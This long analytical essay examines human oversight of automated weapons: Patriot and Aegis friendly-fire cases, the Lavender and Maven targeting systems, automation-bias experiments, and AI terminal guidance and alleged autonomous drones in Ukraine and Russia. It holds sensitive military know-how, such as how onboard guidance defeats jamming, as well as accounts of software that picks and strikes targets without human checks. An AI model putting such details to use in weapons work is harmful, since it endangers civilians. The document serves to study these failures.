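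The curve of the sea also limits radio links. The range of an ordinary radio in kilometres is at most about 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two aerials' heights in metres, so a boat with a two-metre aerial can reach a ship with a 25-metre mast up to about 26 kilometres away. Beyond that, it needs a satellite or an aircraft to relay the signal, and an enemy can jam either link. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and Trinque told senators that this would make a swarm of underwater drones harder to coordinate than a swarm in the air.

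These limits explain much of the American interest in autonomy. Ukraine fights in one small sea, where Trinque said it had managed to "exercise sea control without a navy", and it can devote a whole crew to one boat for one night. The United States is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, where its boats would be much farther from home and the enemy would attack their communications links. However, the boats need software for avoiding other ships long before they need it for choosing targets.

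Even avoiding other ships is hard for software. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and they leave much to a seafarer's judgement. When two motor vessels cross, for instance, the one that has the other on its starboard side must normally give way, but both must keep clear of a vessel that has broken down and cannot manoeuvre. A human helmsman off California would probably have noticed the stopped boat ahead and steered round it, even without a signal. The software had to recognise the problem from its sensors or receive a warning from the people running the test, who were busy with the fault.

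After an attack at sea, the Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect shipwrecked sailors without delay. An uncrewed boat can report where survivors are and might drop a raft, but it cannot lift a wounded man out of the water. A commander who sends only sea drones must still consider what rescue is possible, though the law does not require measures that an operator 500 kilometres away cannot take.

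### Crews, squadrons and contractors

Ukraine's navy does not control all of the country's sea drones. The military intelligence agency runs the Magura boats, and a land brigade's battalion for uncrewed systems carried out the Kinburn mission. That battalion could therefore plan for the boat and the robot together, without asking another service for either.

The US Navy is fitting its uncrewed boats into the existing chain of command. Trinque testified that squadrons of these boats would be the tactical units, under a development group that answers to the commander of naval surface forces. The squadrons prepare sailors and boats, and fleet commanders then combine them with crewed warships. Trinque said people on crewed ships would control the boats in the hardest combat conditions. The plan keeps a named commander responsible for each boat, but it makes the boat depend on a crewed ship close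 enough to control it.

"There is no Navy without sailors," Trinque told the committee, and he meant the uncrewed vessels too. He described how the Navy would staff, train and equip the squadrons, but neither he nor the senators discussed whether sailors trust the boats. After the two accidents, sailors might have good reason not to. A captain who distrusts a drone boat will keep it at a distance, where it is less useful and harder to control. Too much trust would be as dangerous in a crowded strait, if the person watching six boats on a screen assumed that all of them had detected the fishing vessel ahead.

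The bomb-disposal technicians Carpenter studied lived and worked close to their robots, so their stories may not be a good guide to attachment at sea. Sailors have little time to bond with a boat that explodes on its first mission, though they have plenty with an uncrewed ship that serves for five years. Sailors have long named ships and called them "she", but they may feel less attached to a ship that nobody lives aboard.

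Some of the people who know the American boats best may be contractors rather than sailors. Gassler said that in early 2026 her office had extended a contract for a vessel that a company owned and operated, and signed two more for companies to run government-owned boats in support of current operations. If a contractor's technician has learned that one boat tends to surge when its software restarts, the sailor who has to tow it needs to know that too.

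## Human checks on machine-proposed targets

When software proposes a target, a person is often responsible for rejecting it if it is wrong. The operator of the roadside gun does this from her cellar, and a sailor might do it for six drone boats at once. The check fails if that person does not notice the mistake, cannot investigate it, or has orders not to. It was tested in war with the American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 and with the Israeli Lavender software in Gaza twenty years later. Researchers have also measured how readily people give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees.

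### A Tornado on its way home

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics, and a crew in a control station watches the results on a screen. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains that the operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode but only on the loop in automatic mode, when the system fires unless somebody stops it.

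Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, and the crew's screen showed one coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

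The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were just as general because they were based on the many models in use around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

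The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider airspace. (The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.) The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled both modes.

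According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft. In the British summary's account, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, which would mean they failed to stop it. Either way, neither their equipment nor their training gave them the reason they needed to doubt the symbol.

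False alarms are especially dangerous when the real threat is rare, because even a very accurate computer can then be wrong most of the times it recommends firing. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion of Iraq. If the computer misidentified only one returning aircraft in 10,000 as an anti-radiation missile, crews would see a few false alarms. If Iraq fired no such missiles, every alarm would be false.

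### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a second human check by having the batteries keep their launchers on standby. A system in automatic mode then could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted another look at each target before the system attacked it.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and he either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The ready switch was supposed to give people a second look before firing, but in this mode the system fired as soon as a launcher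 was ready. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official summary differs from Hawley's version. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, took the aircraft for a missile aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the others more believable, until all three crews were "increasingly confident" that they had found the same hostile missile. The Post says the command centre then ordered two launches. However, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the report as saying that the centre ordered the battery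 "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's version.

A successful IFF query might have saved White if the batteries were tracking his aircraft, but not if they were tracking a phantom, because then there was nothing to query and his aircraft just happened to be in the line of fire. In both versions, people treated agreement between similar machines as independent confirmation, although whatever causes an error in one Patriot radar may well cause the same error in another.

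Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. Central Command later told the Post that it would not discipline anyone.

### Twenty-three hours and 59 minutes

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. He was not surprised. In 1992 he had warned the Army in a paper about relying on automatic mode, but persuaded no one. When he showed the paper to the investigators 12 years later, one said it had predicted everything.

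Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and Hawley calls its software "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The Army therefore first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed its mind in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each interception. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down, and the Army concluded that it could trust the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

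Major General Michael Vane, in an email to Hawley's laboratory, described the job of supervising an automated weapon as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at staying alert while a machine works correctly for hours. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening, and this can use up the minute they had to stop it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", however many people are at the controls.

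Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had responded by adding more oversight of decisions to fire, and by encouraging trainees to question the computer's classifications and teaching them how. But training had not become much longer, soldiers moved to other jobs before they were proficient, and tests that departed from the script still produced mistakes like those of 2003. The Air Force had also kept the authority to approve every Patriot shot, although a ballistic missile leaves little time for approval.

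Hawley had lost an argument with the Army over this, so he has some interest in blaming trust and training. The RAF inquiry supports him, but it listed seven other contributory factors, several of which would have caused even a well-trained crew to fail. Hawley still accepts automation, warning that operators who insist on approving each shot could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once.

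### The Gettysburg and the jets lost since

The US Navy made a similar mistake in the Red Sea shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024. The cruiser Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two Super Hornet fighters that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the cruiser had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthis, who were attacking the carrier's group that night.

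The ship's captain made the decision to fire, so a person was in the loop. The Navy's investigation held him responsible and called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", but it also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept breaking down. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF had failed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators on the sailors' "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

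The group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late.

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and an official complained that joint exercises had left no time to retry anything that had gone wrong. The Navy has since changed its training and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ship's automated combat system. The Navy also found the IFF fault on other warships.

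The United States has lost at least four more jets to apparent friendly fire in its war with Iran (Abraham, *Iran war*, 2026), but none of these losses is known to involve a machine's misclassification. At least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible for three of them in March, according to sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) instead blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which sounds like another Patriot case. Preliminary findings reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attribute the fourth loss, an F-16 on 4 December, to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

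People can also be wrong when the machine is right. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, includes the case of the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A rule that people should trust their own judgement over the computer's would not have prevented the shootdown.

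These accidents cannot show how often the human check fails, because nobody publishes a record of the times a crew correctly refused to fire, and those refusals leave no accident to investigate. The accidents do show that to veto a target, a crew needs information the machine does not already have, such as a working IFF reply or a call from the pilot.

### Thirty-seven thousand names

A Patriot crew had a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be approaching, but Israeli intelligence officers choosing whom to bomb in Gaza usually had no such deadline. Their targets were people at home. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israel-based +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, describes how the officers worked in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It relies on accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to find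 targets.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The developers had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender, and gives sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months as examples of such characteristics. At its peak, the software marked about 37,000 people.

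About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. One of the six, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill. Other software, including one program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a marked man came home.

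If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it. A sample of 300 would put the true error rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Even that range may be too narrow, because an error rate measured at one threshold is a poor guide to the rate at a lower one. B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the score needed for an attack, which brought in police and civil defence workers. The staff also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than being a fighter. However, 37,000 is the number of people marked, and the number of those whom Israel attacked is unknown.

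The software could make this many mistakes while classifying nearly everyone correctly. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 wrong names would be only about one in 600 of those who were not militants. As with Patriot, a tiny error rate across a large innocent population produces enough mistakes to make up a substantial share of the targets.

Checking the target's sex could catch only some of these errors. If half of the 3,700 had been women, the check would have removed them and left 1,850 men. The real share of women was probably lower, since B. said most mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an elder brother or some other man. The 20-second check would not have revealed that the phone had changed hands.

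More careful checks would have taken far longer, as a simple calculation for the whole list shows.

| Time per name | Total checking time | Ten officers, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | under 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 77 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | about 460 days |

Even a hundred officers would have needed about a month and a half to spend an hour on each name. One of the sources defended the short checks by saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. But B. also said he did dozens of checks a day, and sixty checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes. Unless his other duties filled the rest of the shift, he could have spent several minutes on each name, but he had no instruction to do so.

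Lavender is an imperfect example of automation bias, because the officers describe a policy of accepting the machine's output, and a person who obeys such a policy does not necessarily trust the machine too much. The important human decisions came earlier, when commanders approved the list on the basis of one sample, set the threshold, and chose to attack men in their homes. Two sources said that the army also allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without judging each case separately. If so, an officer could have checked every name perfectly and still have approved strikes that breached the duty of proportionality.

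B. nevertheless said he trusted the software's statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, but answering it would require the error rate of officers who chose targets by hand under the same pressure, and no such figure is public.

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It also says that analysts must examine every target independently and that officers must assess the military advantage and civilian harm of each strike.

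Part of the denial seems to conflict with a private lecture that the head of the AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. In footage that +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army had first used it in 2021. He also insisted that people made the decisions. The rest of the denial may accurately describe the rules, but a directive that requires independent checks does not prove that tired officers carried them out, or that their commanders wanted them to.

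The officers' accounts also cannot all be right. One said that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, yet it reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender at about the two-week mark. Another said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software a few weeks later. The number of people killed after a 20-second check depends on which statements are correct. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems, but it judges that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

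Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. His argument bears most directly on the human check, because an officer's approval records that somebody reviewed the target, whether or not the review could have changed anything.

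### Targets in Iran

The US military also used AI to find targets after it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven drew on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift large amounts of data and said people made the final decisions on what to strike.

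American forces said they had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on each target, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets well before the war, and many people can review targets at the same time. Judging the quality of the checks would require knowing how long reviewers took, what they could see, and how many of Maven's proposals they rejected.

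On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible. Officers had used outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military base. The report did not establish that AI had picked the school, but it suggests how a human check can fail even when nobody trusts software too much. A reviewer who compares a proposed target with an old record will find that they match. Catching the mistake in Minab would have required a recent picture or a person who knew the town.

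### Random advice on whether to kill

In an experiment, researchers know when the machine is wrong and can count how often people go along with it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants played drone operators. The researchers first showed them images of civilians and of the destruction left by drone strikes, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say from memory how it had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

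When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent before the robot's advice to about 50 percent after it, no better than chance. Their confidence also rose or fell depending on whether the robot agreed. In one experiment, the robot's physical presence made no difference compared with its appearance on a screen. In another, people trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one, so appearance mattered much less than whether the robot disagreed.

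The participants had answered for themselves before they heard the advice, and they still gave way to it. This casts doubt on any arrangement that relies on an operator's independent first look as the safeguard. But the task also tested fading memory, and someone who has half forgotten a picture may reasonably defer to a robot that he assumes has stored it. The participants were not soldiers, and they could not zoom in, ask for a second drone or wait. The experiment shows how people behave when they are unsure and cannot look again. That is close to the Patriot crew's position, but much less like that of an officer with a file to read.

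Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a similar decision with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so.

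People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's responses also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described. The sample represented the general public, not soldiers, so armies should not use it to estimate their own error rates. Still, the pattern fits Hawley's account well. A short course that teaches crews how good a system is, without letting them see it fail, could leave them more trusting than people who have never used it.

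### Training and interfaces that help

The timing of the advice makes some difference. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge simulated court cases with help from software that was sometimes wrong. The wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before forming their own opinion. Holbrook's participants deferred to the advice even though they had answered first, so answering first gives an operator only partial protection.

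Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people stop and consider, such as having them decide first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. In a task about choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. An officer with a long queue of targets to review would presumably like them even less, and a half-minute delay is too long when a missile is approaching.

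Explanations can help if they make a mistake easy to spot. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested people solving mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answers easier to check. A message that the truck is "94 percent hostile" gives the operator of the roadside gun nothing to check. A close-up of the supposed weapon beside the raw thermal picture would let her see within seconds that it was a ladder. The date the phone last changed hands would have helped an officer reviewing a Lavender name more than a higher score.

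Interfaces should also show when safeguards are broken. The sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed, and neither did the Tornado's crew. The RAF therefore recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after each take-off. These measures take less effort than months of training, and they would help even an operator who trusts the machine too much.

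Hawley recommends longer and harder training. He wants crews to practice on difficult cases that go beyond rote drills, so that they learn from experience when they can rely on a system. He also wants them to stay in the job long enough to become experts. The RAF inquiry's criticism of Patriot training is consistent with his view, but Hawley cites no trial comparing crews trained this way with others. He also warns that simulators have trouble reproducing the extreme situations in which an operator most needs to step in.

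Armies could test whether reviewers are checking proposed targets or just approving them. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether screeners notice. A targeting office could likewise add names or vehicles it knows to be wrong to the queue, with a block that prevents any attack on them. Even without such tests, armies can use the refusal rate to estimate the most errors reviewers could be catching. If one proposal in ten is wrong, as with Lavender, and reviewers refuse only one in a hundred, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, and fewer if some refusals are mistaken.

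## Attack drones that finish a strike without their pilot

Unlike the Israeli officers in Gaza, who approved targets that software had proposed, pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine usually pick the target themselves. Software known as terminal guidance then completes the strike if the radio link fails. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies use it. Experts disagree about whether either army has gone further and let drones choose their own targets, and the evidence is much better for some alleged cases than for others.

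### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

Pilots steer most small attack drones by live video. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, explains why pilots so often lose control near the end of the flight. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment by drowning out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's jamming often disrupts its own drones. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot aims at where it was, not where it is.

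With terminal guidance, the drone doesn't need the link for the last part of its flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its version works. The pilot finds a truck in a magnified part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and a small computer on the drone takes over. One algorithm tracks the truck from frame to frame, a neural network keeps correcting its outline, and another algorithm flies the drone. The module costs about $50 to $100. If the pilot locks on while the drone is outside the jammer's range, cutting the link no longer stops the attack. LB.ua suggested in October 2026 that jamming might become less effective as AI guidance spread.

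A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but it limits each operator to one drone, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

A drone with terminal guidance is normally semi-autonomous, like the roadside robot that loses contact just after its operator has approved the truck. Once the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack. At 80 kilometres an hour, a drone takes about 14 seconds to fly the last 300 metres, 45 seconds to fly a kilometre and a minute and a half to fly two. Locking on from farther away protects better against jamming, but it also leaves more time for a bus to pull up beside the target when nobody can stop the drone.

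### From search to impact

An attack has five stages, and software has taken over some of them much faster than others.

| Stage | Common in combat | In trials or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A pilot watches the video, and software may fly the route | Software hunts through an area by itself |
| Recognition | Software marks possible targets for the pilot | Software identifies targets with nobody checking |
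| Choice | A person marks the target | Software picks the target |
| Approach | Software flies the drone after the pilot locks on | Software predicts how the target will dodge |
| Impact | Software crashes the drone into the target | Software times the release of a bomb (still in laboratory tests in early 2025) |

Small drones tend to have a pilot for the flight out and software for the final approach. By contrast, the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that has reportedly made most of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies part of its route by itself. According to CSIS, a person still mainly steered its final approach, on one mission from more than 1,250 kilometres away.

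Recognition software improved quickly. CSIS reports that its range grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A module from the company ZIR System can detect and lock on to a target from a kilometre away. The company was also working on drones that would find and attack targets in a set area with no link.

Interceptors, the drones that hunt other drones, have come closer to full automation. Odessa Journal describes a system tested in combat near Kharkiv in which an operator selects an incoming Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, and authorises the attack. Software then guides the interceptor to it. Ukraine's defence ministry said such systems automate up to 95 percent of the engagement, which is the software's share of the work and not its hit rate. In the BBC report *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*,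 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, who sells this kind of software, said that thousands of fully computer-guided interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026. The deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said in the same report that no complete system existed yet. Full autonomy is easier to justify here than elsewhere because a Shahed has nobody on board, but the software must still not mistake a crewed aircraft for one.

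### Hit rates

Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeeded only 10–15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots managed only 30–50 percent. In the study's main comparison, autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance.

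| | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small drones | 10 to 15% | about 7 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30 to 50% | 2 to about 3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | about 1.3 to 1.4 |

This agrees with CSIS's statement that units often needed one or two of these drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS also says strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed", but that holds only if about 20 percent succeeded before. If 10 percent did, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. For the most skilled pilots, it would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times.

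All of these numbers come from interviews. Several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on the 70 to 80 percent, but CSIS does not present a log of launches and hits to confirm it. Some of the companies sell the software. The people interviewed may also have used guided drones on clearer targets or given them to better crews, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

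The reported success rate also depends on which drones they counted. Suppose 40 of every 100 drones crash, lose contact or find nothing before the pilot can lock on. Terminal guidance cannot help those 40, so if it hit with 75 percent of the rest, the success rate per launch would be 45 percent. A rate of 70 to 80 percent is therefore more plausible for drones that locked on than for all those launched, unless few were lost on the way.

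Ukrainian forces expect terminal guidance to strike within a "reasonable radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak points and disable it rather than destroy it.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, and predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". That seems far too high, because if half the drones hit three or four times as often and the total number of drones stays the same, there would be 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

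No comparable hit rate for 2026 seems to be public. The available figures measure other things, such as how well software recognises vehicles, and a drone can recognise a tank correctly and still miss it. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. In his demonstration, the software displayed a percentage above each vehicle, up to 90 for some of the closer ones and lower for those in the background. These percentages are the software's own confidence scores, and they can be read as the share of correct answers only if somebody has checked them against many similar pictures.

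An anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces was more critical. In trials at the front, he told Euromaidan Press, drones with AI assistance often missed things that a pilot with good eyes would spot, even tanks in open fields. He gave no failure rate, but unlike Hipp, he wasn't selling a product.

### Claims of full autonomy

A drone that chose its own targets would have military advantages beyond resistance to jamming. It could take off farther from the front, which matters because drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Walrus, said one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

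Sources disagree on whether such drones exist. Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no drone yet combines navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. Walrus, one of the interviewees, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years. The same month, Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, described full autonomy as increasingly common among both sides' drones. Some of this disagreement is about whether to count experiments or only routine use, so the individual cases are more informative.

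The best-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Tripoli government forces had used drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 in 2020 to pursue retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The panel did not describe a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or say that one had killed anyone, though many newspapers took the report to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Wreckage can show that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not whether an operator or the drone itself chose the targets.

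The Russian V2U is better documented. Ukrainian military intelligence took captured ones apart and announced in June 2025 that the drone selected targets autonomously, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's intel reveals inside look at Russia’s new V2U strike drone* (2025). The agency said the drone used a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. A month earlier, Serhii Flash, who reports on drones on Telegram, had described seven V2Us circling over the village of Velykyi Burluk before they reportedly dived at cars and people in the market. One had coloured markings on its wings, which he said helped the drones recognise each other.

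Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, a year after writing that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Her reasons for the new judgement include the drones' behaviour and Ukrainian analysts' finding that captured V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. However, Calibre Defence reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, an operator could fly the V2U over a mobile phone network, with a Ukrainian SIM card on board. Russia may have built different versions. If it didn't, one of these accounts is wrong, and a drone with a working phone link might have had a pilot. The seven drones over the market could also have been following a programmed route to a place that a person had picked.

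The strongest evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station crashed into a wall and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), investigators found Nvidia computers but no antennas in the wreckage of this and other drones in the city. Ukrainian officials said the files were unencrypted and included terrain pictures for navigation and code showing that the drone's software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks. Experts and officials concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it chose its exact target, most likely the tanks.

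The New York Times photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the account of what the software did comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and the experts who agreed with them.

Even if they are right about the software, it is debatable whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. If the petrol station was the target, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised on the way, the software had much more freedom. A pilot might have avoided the wall or noticed Bubynets running, but in either case a person had already decided to attack a civilian place by sending a drone to a petrol station in a city.

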